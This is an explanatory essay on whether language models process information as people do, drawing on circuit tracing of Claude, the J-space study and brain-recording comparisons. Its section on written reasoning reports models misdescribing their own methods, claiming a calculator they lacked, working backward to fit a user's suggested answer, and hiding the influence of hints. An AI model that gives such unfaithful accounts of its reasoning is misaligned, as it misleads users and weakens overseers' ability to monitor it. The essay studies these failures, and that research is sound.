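Some failures resemble potemkins more closely. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to reason about worlds with altered physical laws. In 23 of 60 cases, a model got the direction of an effect right but its size wrong. Models could also describe how something decayed in each of several domains without recognizing that the same law applied in all of them.

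Models can also answer a question correctly while getting wrong the simpler judgments it seems to require. *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) broke questions about physical scenes into such judgments. Models that made all of them correctly were hardly more likely to answer the main question correctly, and sometimes less likely. The study concludes that the models were using shortcuts. This would surprise us in a student, whose right answers usually depend on getting the earlier steps right.

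Critics and defenders of language models have argued for years about what it shows when a newer model stops making an old mistake. *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling* points out that later models soon fixed most of the errors that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had listed in earlier ones. Marcus replied that the newer models simply had more data about how people use words, and still had the same underlying fault, the lack of a model of the world. Retesting the old errors can't settle this, because developers may have trained the new model on those questions. It would help if Marcus did what Gilestro asks of sceptics and named in advance some new questions that a system without a model of the world should fail.

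The mistakes are evidence against a model's competence only on the tasks where they occur, so a model that can't count regions in a picture may still be excellent at mathematics. Like the nonsense-word translations that people largely can't do, they are better evidence about whether models process information as we do. A system that solves research-level mathematics but fails at counting that nearly anyone can do probably works differently from us, at least in how it handles pictures.

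## How Claude adds numbers and how it says it adds them

A model's mistakes can suggest that it works differently from people, but researchers can also look inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They asked it for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school, but they found that the network had used a different method.

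### Tracing an answer

Anthropic's researchers can read every number in the network, but the numbers are hard to interpret. A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this problem.

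The researchers train a second network to imitate the model's neurons using units called features, which are easier to interpret. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, but it is trained to use few at once, so only about 235 are active for each token. To work out what a feature represents, a researcher looks at the texts that activate it. If the texts are all about Texas, for instance, the researcher labels the feature "Texas". The team then replaces the neurons with the features and calls the result a replacement model.

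The researchers take one prompt at a time and calculate how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the answer. They draw these influences as a graph, remove the weak connections and group features that play similar roles.

The graph describes the replacement model, which might reach Claude's answer in a different way. To check, the researchers weaken or strengthen the activity in Claude itself that corresponds to a feature and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

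Claude correctly completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin, or it could have identified the state first. Lindsey and colleagues' graph of the computation contained both a direct path from Dallas to Austin and a path through Texas. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said Dallas, so the step through the state affected the answer.

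### Two routes to 95

In the graph for 36 + 59, one pathway estimates the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. Another pathway finds that the last digit is 5, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The pathways then combine to give 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5. The model doesn't have to carry a 1, because the estimate already includes the extra ten.

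The last-digit pathway depends on a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs such entries. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Let *g*(*a*) be the contribution of the first number and *h*(*b*) that of the second. Then

$$[g(1)+h(4)]+[g(2)+h(3)]=[g(1)+h(3)]+[g(2)+h(4)]$$

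A feature that adds a contribution from each number and responds when the total passes a threshold can't detect "the sum is 5" directly. If it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because those pairs use the same four contributions. The network instead detects particular pairs first and then combines them.

The interventions mostly agreed with the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit pathway weakened, but the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact. Claude then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. That answer alone doesn't rule out the school method, since 9 + 9 also carries a 1. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 we would expect if Claude had added 6 to 6. The result was clearer when the researchers suppressed the feature for the pair 6 and 9. Claude's answers then spread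 over a range of about five numbers, as we would expect if it still had the estimate but had lost the last digit.

Nobody could have learned this from Claude's answers, because both methods give 95. Even a wrong answer of 85 could come from a forgotten carry or a slightly low estimate.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that don't look like sums. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which first appeared in 1960. To predict the volume's year, 1995, Claude has to add 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence of competence, because a system that had only memorised sums would be unlikely to use the same component for a date in a citation.

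### Why the explanation was wrong

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another. Training adjusted the weights until they produced correct sums, without recording how they did it. The training text also contained many explanations of addition, nearly all by people, and Claude learned to write similar ones. Its reply would be a good answer to a child who asked how to get 95, but it doesn't describe how the network got it.

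When a user asks Claude how it added two numbers, Claude would probably say it carried the 1 whether or not it did. Its answer is therefore almost no evidence about the method it used, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

However, Claude's wrong description is weak evidence that it is unlike us, because people also misdescribe what they do. Most cyclists would say that they turn left by steering left, although they first steer slightly to the right. Claude's method is better evidence of a difference, but it is only partly unfamiliar. Many adults know the sums of single digits by heart, and people can also estimate the size of a sum, but those who learned column addition do not usually combine the two this way.

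### A rhyme before the line

In another test, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A system that produces one word at a time might choose a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, and the researchers expected Claude to do this.

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line that ended naturally in "habit". They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and 70% of the time Claude ended the line with the word they had chosen. One poem about moonlight originally ended with "the peaceful night", but with "rabbit" activated it ended with "a lone white rabbit".

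The chosen word also affected the rest of the line. In the first couplet, the "rabbit" features made Claude more likely to write "like", which prepares for a comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers tested changing the features at different points, the final word changed only if they made the change at the line break.

"Planning" is a good word for this. The researchers found that Claude, like a person planning a line, considers possible endings before writing the line, and that the ending it chooses affects the words that lead up to it.

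But Claude doesn't always plan what it writes. In one test, it had to put together the first letters of four words, which spelled "BOMB". The network worked out the letters separately and never combined them into a representation of the word before writing it. The researchers also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their features didn't capture every planned word or because Claude sometimes improvised.

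### What the tracing can miss

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successes, and even in those they explained only a small part of what the network did. The examples show that Claude sometimes plans a rhyme, but not how much of its writing involves planning.

The replacement model also copies the original imperfectly. In a test that left out the easiest tokens, a replacement for a smaller model chose the same next token as the original only half the time. The researchers correct the differences for each prompt they study, but they cannot interpret the corrections.

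The graphs also take attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, from the original run without explaining it. When Claude correctly answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph did not show how it chose 1945. People have to label the features, and they can get the labels wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought that a feature for adding 6 and 9 was a feature for any sum ending in 5, even though arithmetic is much easier to check than most subjects.

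*Circuit Tracing* calls the imitating network a cross-layer transcoder. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this tool on a small artificial model whose workings were known. The transcoder could turn a chain of several steps into parallel one-step paths that gave the same outputs. Training it to use few features could encourage this, and there was preliminary evidence of similar distortions in real language models.

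This criticism matters more for the addition result than for the rhymes. A tool that turns chains into parallel paths might make a step-by-step method of adding look like two separate pathways. That error is less likely here because Ameisen and colleagues cite studies that used other methods and also found language models adding through parallel estimates of size and remainder. For the rhymes, the main evidence is that changing Claude's internal activity changed the lines it wrote, and a misleading graph could not have caused that change.

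According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations have since worked together to replicate and extend this kind of tracing. The results for Claude 3.5 Haiku still don't show how the larger models of 2026 add or write verse.

### Reasoning that comes before the answer

The long passage that a reasoning model writes before it answers often reads like someone thinking aloud, with false starts and second thoughts. The network takes this passage as input while producing the rest, so it can affect the answer, unlike Claude's description of its addition, which came afterward. Readers usually also assume that the passage describes what determined the answer.

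Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude's written steps matched its computation in one case but not in two others. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, its steps matched the graph of its computation, which showed it working out the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, although it didn't have one. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so Claude was probably guessing.

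In the last case, Claude had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Claude divided 4 by 5 and wrote the result, 0.8, as if it had calculated the cosine. It then multiplied 0.8 by 5 to get the user's answer. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's reasoning changed to reach the new one. In the square root problem, it kept giving the correct answer despite the wrong suggestions.

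*Lie to Me* (2026), a study of written reasoning, describes a larger experiment with two models from early 2025. The researchers added six types of hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the reasoning when a hint had influenced the answer. It reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Passages that left out the hint's influence were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so length is a poor sign of candour, even if a reader takes it as a sign of care.

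We can use the 25% to estimate what a reader learns when the reasoning doesn't mention a hint. Suppose the reasoning never mentions a hint that didn't influence the answer. It then omits the hint 75% of the time when the hint influenced the answer, and 100% of the time when it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.75, so the omission only slightly lowers the odds that the hint influenced the answer.

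But a model that doesn't mention a hint may still have used the other steps it wrote down, just as a student who has seen the answer at the back of the book may still do some of the working. Multiple-choice questions may also make written reasoning look less useful than it is, because a model can pick an option without writing anything down. On a long calculation, it may need to write down intermediate results to reach the answer.

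### The case against calling it thought

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) object to calling this text "reasoning" or "thinking". They prefer "intermediate tokens", which means only that the model produces them before the solution. They accept that producing this text can improve the answers, but they argue that the usual names imply that it resembles the steps a person might take and shows users how the model reached its answer. They think this misleads people about how to use the models and leads to questionable research.

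*Beyond Semantics* (2025) supports this position with an experiment. Researchers trained small networks to find paths through mazes, using examples that included the steps of a search program as well as the solution. In some versions, they replaced the steps with those for other mazes. Networks trained on these irrelevant steps solved mazes about as well as those trained on the correct ones, and sometimes better. Intermediate text can therefore help a network without meaning what a reader would take it to mean. The paper suggests that this text may work as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely.

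The maze networks learned from a program's search steps, whereas language models are first trained on a great deal of human writing, in which the steps of an argument are usually relevant to its conclusion. The experiment therefore shows that intermediate text can be useful even when it is meaningless, but not that a language model's reasoning is usually meaningless. In the square root example, the text did match the computation.

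Researchers could test a particular answer by changing one written step and seeing whether the answer changes as it should. If someone changes 0.8 to 0.6 in a model's working and the model then reaches the result that follows from 0.6, the step is part of how it got there. This would not show why the model wrote 0.8, which was the problem in the cosine example. *Beyond Semantics* recommends not relying on intermediate tokens to monitor safety-critical systems until there is better evidence that the tokens correspond to what happens inside the model.

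### Words that a model is ready to use

If a model's text can misdescribe its workings, researchers might instead look for the words it is ready to use but hasn't written. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a tool for this, the Jacobian lens. At each layer, a network represents a token as a long list of numbers, *h*. The lens measures how a small change in that list would affect the network's final layer, and so the words it produces:

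$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here ℓ is the layer, *t* is the token's position, and *t′* is the same position or a later one. The researchers average the effect over many positions in a thousand prompts to find words that the activity tends to make the model output across contexts, rather than in only one. Multiplying the current *h* by *J* and converting the result to word scores gives a ranked list of these words.

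In one example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It wrote only the numbers, but while it counted, the lens picked up "thoughts", "consciousness", "halfway" and "done". The last two were not in the prompt or the output, which suggests that the network was tracking its progress.

Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns of activity that combine a few of these words the J-space. They report that a model can use these patterns for internal reasoning, bring them up when instructed to, and apply them to many tasks. Most of the network's activity lay outside the J-space. When they suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

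These properties resemble those described by global workspace theory, which is about how information becomes consciously accessible in the brain. According to the theory, many specialised processes work separately, and a small selection of information becomes available to all of them at once, so people can report it and reason with it. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, comment on the findings at Anthropic's invitation in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Their questions led to changes in the report before its publication.

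Gurnee and colleagues make a claim only about function and take no position on whether a model has subjective experience. They also don't claim that a model has the brain's whole workspace. In the theory, signals travel back and forth between the workspace and the specialised processes, but the sharing they found happens during a single pass through the layers. The basic form of their tool finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explanation that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the result doesn't show whether Claude has experiences.

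The researchers searched for representations that the model can put into words, and found that these representations also matter for reasoning. A training experiment supports this. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in conversations without interruptions, which they had not trained it on. Removing the new representations from the J-space mostly undid the improvement.

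This could explain why a model's descriptions of itself might be accurate on some subjects and wrong on others. A model may be able to report a concept in its J-space but not the processing outside it, which might include the two pathways for addition. But a model can also be ready to say something false, as Claude was when it said it had carried the 1.

### When a mental word fits

In these cases, "adds" and "plans" describe Claude correctly, but "carries the 1" doesn't. The distinction between shallow and deep mental words in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) helps explain why. Shallow words apply because of what a system does, however it does it, while deep words apply only if the system works in a particular way.

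Shevlin's example of a deep concept is mental imagery. Some people report having no mental images but can still judge accurately whether two shapes are the same object rotated. We say that they did the task without imagery, not that they have an unusual kind of it, because imagery is only one way of doing the task. Carrying is likewise only one way of adding, so a correct sum can't show that Claude carried. Adding is a much shallower concept, and correct answers to new sums are good evidence that Claude adds.

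The words "believes" and "wants" may be shallow too. We take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance when we predict what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. For example, we can predict a chess computer's moves by supposing that it wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett held that when this works reliably, it picks out a real pattern in the system's behaviour, and that having beliefs amounts to being predictable in this way. On his view, we can say that Claude knows what 36 + 59 is. But someone who also expected Claude to report its method as a knowledgeable and honest person would might wrongly conclude that it had carried the 1.

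The philosopher Jerry Fodor set a more demanding standard. He held that a belief is a structured representation inside the system that helps to cause its behaviour, so a system could be predictable in Dennett's way and still have no beliefs. Circuit tracing can provide some of the evidence Fodor's standard requires, such as showing that the "Texas" features represent something and affect the answer. That isn't enough, because Fodor also required thoughts to have parts that the system can systematically recombine.

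Shevlin compares three ways of thinking about language models. Some people see them as mindless machines, often because a description of the mechanism seems to leave nothing to explain in mental terms, but a description of the brain would then do the same for people. Others say the model is role-playing, a view that works well for an assistant's claims about bodily sensations. But role play normally involves an actor with real intentions, and anyone who denies that the model has intentions must explain why the character behaves so consistently.

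Shevlin finds more promise in a third view, that models are minimal cognitive agents with states that resemble beliefs and desires to some degree. These states can also differ from ours. A chatbot's belief, for example, may last only for one conversation and come with no feelings about being wrong. Shevlin leaves consciousness aside and does not claim to have shown that models have beliefs in the human sense.

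The rhyme illustrates this graded approach. "Rabbit" worked like an intention because it was there before the line and guided the words towards it. We can call it a plan without supposing that Claude wanted to write about rabbits or felt pleased with the result. To decide whether a mental word fits, we can work out what it implies and check for each part. For instance, Gurnee and colleagues report finding emotional reactions such as "panic" in the J-space. Panic in a person involves the thought of danger, a racing heart and an urge to escape, and a readiness to produce the word "panic" establishes none of these.

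## Language models compared with recordings of the brain

Circuit tracing can show how a network reached an answer, but to compare the network with people we also need evidence of what happens in the human brain. Neuroscientists can record a person's brain activity while the person reads or listens to a text, give a model the same text, and measure how closely the model's internal activity matches the recording. This is the most direct test so far of whether models and people process language in similar ways.

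### How an encoding study works

In a typical study, a person lies in an fMRI scanner and listens to a story. About every two seconds, the scanner measures blood oxygen in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain called voxels. Blood oxygen rises after nerve cells become more active. Other studies use MEG, which picks up magnetic fields outside the head, or electrodes that surgeons have placed on the brains of people with epilepsy. Both are fast enough to follow the response to a single word.

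The researchers then run the same story through a language model and save its activations, the numbers that each layer produces for each token. Many of these studies use GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 48 layers that each produce 1,600 numbers per token. For each voxel, a linear regression learns how much weight to give each number:

$$\hat{y}_t = w_1x_{1,t} + w_2x_{2,t} + \dots + w_nx_{n,t}$$

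Here the *x*'s are the activations at time *t*, the *w*'s are the weights, and *ŷ* is the predicted response of the voxel. With 1,600 weights and a few hundred measurements, a regression could fit almost any set of responses, so researchers usually penalise large weights and score the predictions only on text they did not use to fit the regression. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured responses.

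No model can be expected to reach a correlation of 1, because the recordings are noisy. Researchers estimate the highest correlation a model could reach, called the noise ceiling, for instance by predicting one person's responses from other people's. A model with a correlation of 0.30 reaches 60% of a ceiling of 0.50. Studies that report explained variance square both numbers, so the same result looks much weaker, at 0.09 out of 0.25, or 36%.

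A high score shows that the model's activations contain information that helps predict the brain's response, but not that the model got this information by the same steps as the brain. The regression can also reweight the activations freely to fit that response.

### Three early studies

Martin Schrimpf and colleagues published the most cited of these studies in 2021, comparing 43 models with three sets of recordings. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) summarises its main findings. GPT-2 XL accounted for 100% of the explainable variance in one set, and models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted the recordings better. Even networks with random weights predicted the recordings surprisingly well. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction fundamentally shapes how people understand language, and that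 the transformer, the design behind most current language models, may make a network more brain-like even without training.

*Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022) used fMRI and MEG recordings from a much larger group of 102 people, who read separate Dutch sentences. In fMRI, activations from a middle layer of a language model reached an average correlation of 0.048, against a ceiling of 0.060. Both numbers are small because a single voxel's response to a single sentence is very noisy. In MEG, the model reached 0.041, about twice the ceiling of 0.020, which shows that the ceiling is an estimate, not a hard limit.

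Caucheteux and King also trained many networks and tested them at 100 stages of training. The match with the brain generally improved as the networks got better at predicting words, but the best predictors did not have the closest match. In fMRI, the match peaked in networks that predicted 32% of words correctly and was lower in those that reached 46%. Networks with random weights, which had not yet learned any language, scored 0.019, about a third of the ceiling.

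In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), Goldstein, Zada and colleagues looked for prediction in the brain more directly. They first had 50 people guess each of the 5,113 words in the transcript of a 30-minute podcast before seeing that word. People guessed 28% of the words correctly, and the words they predicted well were mostly the ones GPT-2 predicted well (a correlation of 0.79).

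Nine patients with electrodes on their brains then listened to the podcast without trying to guess anything. Their brain activity contained information about a word up to 800 milliseconds before they heard it. When GPT-2 predicted the wrong word, the activity before the word matched GPT-2's prediction, while the activity afterwards matched the word the patients heard. About 400 milliseconds after a word began, activity was also higher for words to which GPT-2 had given a low probability.

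GPT-2 represents a word differently depending on its context. A "shot", for example, can be a photograph, a drink or an attempt to score. These contextual representations predicted the patients' brain activity better than a fixed representation for each word did. Swapping GPT-2's representations between different occurrences of the same word, such as "monkey", made the predictions much worse.

Goldstein and colleagues concluded that brains and language models share three principles: they predict the next word, compare the prediction with the word that comes, and represent words in context. They also wrote that the internal mechanisms differ. People who cite the study as proof of human-like processing can easily miss this qualification.

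### Prediction or general knowledge of language

In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) tested whether we can conclude that the brain works by predicting words if better predictors match it better. They used fMRI recordings of five people who had each listened to about five hours of podcasts. Across 97 representations of language from various models, they found a correlation of 0.847 between how well a representation predicted the next word and how well it predicted the brain recordings.

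They then measured how useful each representation was for predicting the other 96. This general usefulness correlated just as closely with the match to the brain, at 0.864. To show how little such correlations prove, they also scored each representation on how well it predicted the activations of a network that translates English into German. That score had a correlation of 0.780 with the match to the brain. The reasoning used to conclude that the brain's purpose is prediction would therefore also imply that the listeners' brains were translating the podcasts into German, although none of the listeners spoke it fluently.

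Antonello and Huth argue that a network trained to predict words has to pick up many features of language, such as parts of speech and topics. These features are useful for many purposes, including predicting how a brain responds to language.

GPT-2's last layer is the best at predicting the next word, but the match with the brain peaked 60% to 80% of the way through the network and then fell steeply. Adding the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 to its best layer did not significantly improve predictions of brain activity. If the brain represented its guess about the next word as GPT-2 does, adding the last layer should have improved those predictions somewhere in the brain.

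Antonello and Huth leave open the possibility that the brain makes predictions, but they suggest that even the activity Goldstein and colleagues found before a word might reflect information that the brain had gathered for another purpose and that happened to help predict the next word. This objection is weaker in cases where the activity matched a wrong guess, but a wrong guess usually fits the context too.

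### What word counts and timing can explain

Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the three sets of recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. In one set, people read passages of three or four sentences. The original analysis assigned sentences to training and testing at random, so the regression could learn from the first, second and fourth sentences of a passage and be tested on the third.

Brain recordings change slowly, so measurements a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is reading. To show how much this matters, the researchers built a model that contained no language and represented sentences as similar only if they came from the same passage and were close together in time. With the random split, it predicted the brain recordings about as well as GPT-2 XL or better. When the researchers held out whole passages, its score fell to zero because it had no information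 connecting one passage to another. GPT-2 XL's score also fell, but stayed significantly above zero.

When whole passages were held out for testing, models that use context no longer showed a reliable relation between how well they predicted the next word and how closely they matched the brain recordings. Transformers that read only from left to right had no consistent advantage over transformers that read in both directions or over recurrent networks.

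The researchers then asked how much of the remaining match simple features could explain. They used the number of words in a sentence and its position in the passage, or similar measures for the other recordings. To find the overlap, they compared the variance explained by the simple features, by the model, and by both together:

$$\Omega = 1-\frac{R^2_{\text{both}}-R^2_{\text{simple}}}{R^2_{\text{model}}}$$

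Suppose, with invented figures, that GPT-2 XL explains 10% of the variance alone, the simple features explain 9%, and the two together explain 10.5%. GPT-2 XL then adds 1.5 percentage points to what the simple features explain. That is 15% of what GPT-2 XL explains alone, so the simple features account for the other 85%.

| What people did | Number of people | Share of GPT-2 XL's match that simple features explained |
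|---|---|---|
| Read short passages in a scanner | 10 | over 85% |
| Read separate sentences, recorded with electrodes | 5 | over 80% |
| Listened to stories in a scanner | 5 | nearly 100% |

For the passages, the simple features also included a fixed representation of each word's meaning. For GPT-2 XL with random weights, the number of words and their position explained over 98% of the match in all three sets. An untrained network has learned nothing about language, but its activations still vary with the number and position of the words it receives. This is enough to explain the match without supposing that the network's design is brain-like.

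Despite this overlap, the brain may respond to more than word counts and position. In the separate sentences, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the meaning builds up. Position may therefore predict brain activity partly because it tracks how much meaning has built up, and GPT-2 XL could represent that meaning accurately. The recordings also contain little data, which puts a model with 1,600 numbers per token at a disadvantage against one with only a few. They are poorly suited to deciding between these explanations, but the original study drew its strong conclusions from them.

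### What has held up

Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who worked on the podcast study with Goldstein, reviewed a preprint of the reanalysis. In *Open reviews* (Nastase, 2025), he calls its criticism of the random splits "unequivocally correct" but warns readers not to dismiss the whole field because of it. He lists studies by Caucheteux and King, Goldstein and colleagues, and Huth's group that kept their training and test text properly apart, though he admits that the list is biased towards work he knows. But Hadidi and colleagues later reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings and found only one with random splits. They too say that their results do not show that the field in general has failed.

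The match also depends on language. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) compares models trained to fill in missing words with similar networks trained to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. The protein models scored at most 0.03, while the lowest-scoring text model scored 0.23. So the type of network and the task of filling gaps aren't enough to produce the match. This result fits the idea that models and brains share processing, but it fits Antonello and Huth's explanation equally well, since protein sequences contain no features of English.

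A correlation between a model and the brain would be more informative if changing one changed the other as expected. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to predict brain activity badly while keeping their ability to predict text. Across more than 200 tasks, these models did worse than comparable ones that still matched the brain, especially on tasks about meaning and grammar. The information that helps predict brain activity is therefore also useful to the model. But removing generally useful information about language would harm both the match and the model's abilities, whether or not the brain uses that information in the same way.

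Some evidence compares the order of processing steps in models and the brain. In Caucheteux and King's MEG recordings, a network that recognises printed characters matched the brain best about 100 milliseconds after a word appeared. Adding the meanings of single words improved the match most at about 400 milliseconds, and then adding context improved it most at about one second. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* reports that the order of a language model's layers corresponds to the timing of the brain's responses. A matching order is better evidence of shared processing than a single score, though many different systems would have to recognise words before they could combine them.

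The preprint *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports the most negative recent result. It requires a model to pass several tests at once. For example, the model's predictions must beat those from activations shifted in time so that they no longer line up with the words. None of the 146 combined results passed.

Jia also put a brain recording in the model's place to check whether the tests could recognise a real match. Repeated recordings passed in one collection, but in a collection of brain recordings from podcast listeners, one listener's brain did not pass as a match for another's. A model's failure on that second collection therefore means little. Only 35 of the 414 basic comparisons had a positive correlation, so Jia's analysis hardly detected the match that other researchers have found. The analysis is a reason to demand stricter controls, but it is poor evidence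 that the match doesn't exist.

The best-supported conclusion is that language models and brains carry some of the same information about language, especially when people hear long, natural stories. This overlap would be likely if they processed language in the same way, but also if they were different systems that had each learned a lot about language. The likelihood ratio for shared processing is therefore above 1 but probably modest. In the reanalysis, left-to-right transformers, two-way transformers and recurrent networks matched the brain about equally well, even though they process text differently and can't all work as the brain does in detail.

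These studies also mostly used small or old models. Outside researchers usually can't read the activations of the leading commercial models of 2026, so we know little about how well those models match the brain.

### Language and reasoning in the brain

Many encoding studies focus on the language network, a set of areas mostly on the left side of the brain. Researchers find it in each person by comparing the brain's response to real sentences with its response to strings of nonsense words. Even a perfect match between a model and this network would leave much of human thought untested, because the network does not seem to do most of our reasoning.

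Part of the evidence comes from people with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with extensive damage to the left side of the brain and severe problems with grammar. All three could still do arithmetic, including calculations with brackets. Mahowald and colleagues review other cases of people with severe aphasia who can play chess, solve logical problems or work out what someone else is thinking.

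Brain imaging of healthy people supports the same division. The language network responds strongly when people read or hear sentences, but very little when they do sums, solve logic problems or read computer code. Other networks become active instead, including one that responds to many kinds of demanding task.

This evidence concerns adults, so it doesn't show that a child could learn arithmetic or logic without language. The networks also have to work together on some tasks, such as reading and solving a word problem. But in adults, the two abilities are separate enough that a person can lose most of one and keep much of the other.

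A match with the language network is therefore mainly evidence about formal competence, the command of a language's rules and patterns. Even if GPT-2 represents words in context somewhat as we do, that is only weak evidence that it also reasons like us.

Models can also predict activity outside the language network, since people picture places and think about characters when they listen to a story. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* examines the brain responses that models predict badly. The two themes that stood out were social and emotional understanding and physical common sense, both of which belong largely to functional competence. When the researchers trained GPT-2 XL further on material about these themes, its match with the brain improved, so the gap was at least partly a lack of knowledge that more training can supply. The study used only stories, and other kinds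 of text might reveal other gaps.

De Varda and colleagues compared the reasoning of models and people more directly. They found that, across seven tasks, reasoning models wrote more tokens on problems that took people longer, and interpreted this as a sign that the models align with human reasoning. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues object in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (2026) that the correlation doesn't show a shared cause. Harder problems tend to take longer by almost any method. For example, a longer password takes more time both for a person guessing a friend's password and for a program trying every combination, even though they may be using different methods.

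### Human or alien

People on AI forums have argued for years over whether language models think like us. The forum post *Do deep neural networks have brain like representations* lists the brain studies among the reasons to think that networks and brains represent things in similar ways.

People who think language models are not human-like argue that a system can predict a process well without resembling it. A programmer can often work out what a short Python program will print by following its logic, without thinking about the machine instructions the computer carries out to print it. Similarly, a language model might predict what people write without doing what people do when they write it.

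They give a similar reply about errors that models and people share. A system can get a hard question wrong in many ways, and two systems of similar ability will often fail on the same questions. A tired proofreader may miss "form" where the author meant "from" because they saw the word they expected, and a spell-checker may miss it because "form" is in its dictionary.

Other people argue that language models are thoroughly human. Engineers often train one network on the outputs of another, and the new network learns much of what the old one had learned. Human writing is the output of human brains, so on this view, training on it copies something of those brains into the model. They also argue that brains and models learn from similar data with similar objectives, and that only a few solutions are efficient enough to work, so both should arrive at much the same representations.

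One critic answered by imagining a machine with unlimited computing power that considers every program that could have produced its data. It would learn to predict the same data as we do, but it would not have to think like a person. A defender replied that such a machine would end up simulating actual people. But a machine that contains a detailed simulation of a person need not itself work like a person. The argument from similar data and aims is therefore incomplete without evidence about the representations themselves. The brain studies provide some of this evidence for language, but much less for planning or judgment.

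In *The space of minds*, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI and Tesla, gives a different reason to expect alien minds, which is that different pressures shape animals and language models. Evolution shaped animals to stay alive in a dangerous world, compete for status, form alliances and raise young. Failing at any of many tasks could kill an animal, so evolution favoured general ability. Developers train language models to imitate text, then to solve particular kinds of problem and to please users. A model doesn't die when it fails at a task such as counting the letters in "strawberry", so nothing forces its abilities to be even.

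This explains why a model might solve research mathematics and still fail at simple visual counting. It also gives a reason to doubt that models have drives such as fear or hunger just because they write about them. But different pressures can lead to similar mechanisms. Octopuses and people separately evolved eyes with a lens and a retina because both needed to form an image. Predicting what people write may likewise require some of the representations that people use. Karpathy himself allows for this when he says that the models' reliance on human writing makes the distinction less clear.

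Several kinds of observation could help decide between these views. A model that shares our processing should predict brain recordings better than equally capable models that work differently, even on text written to separate meaning from word counts and position. Existing comparisons mostly fail to find such differences. Researchers could also disable the parts of a model that handle grammar. If its arithmetic survived, as it did in the men with aphasia, the model and the brain would be organised alike in at least that respect. Researchers could do this with interventions like the one that changed Claude's rhymes, which, unlike a regression, test causes.

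A third position in the forum debate is that models resemble people making snap judgments, rather than people thinking carefully. Its proponent suggested training a person and a network on the same unfamiliar sequence and comparing their mistakes. Matching mistakes throughout learning would be better evidence of shared processing than similar final scores. Han and McClelland made a broadly similar comparison and found that people generalised better than models from one new task. This result counts against the idea that people and models learn in the same way, although a model could still use what it has already learned in a more human way than it learns something new.
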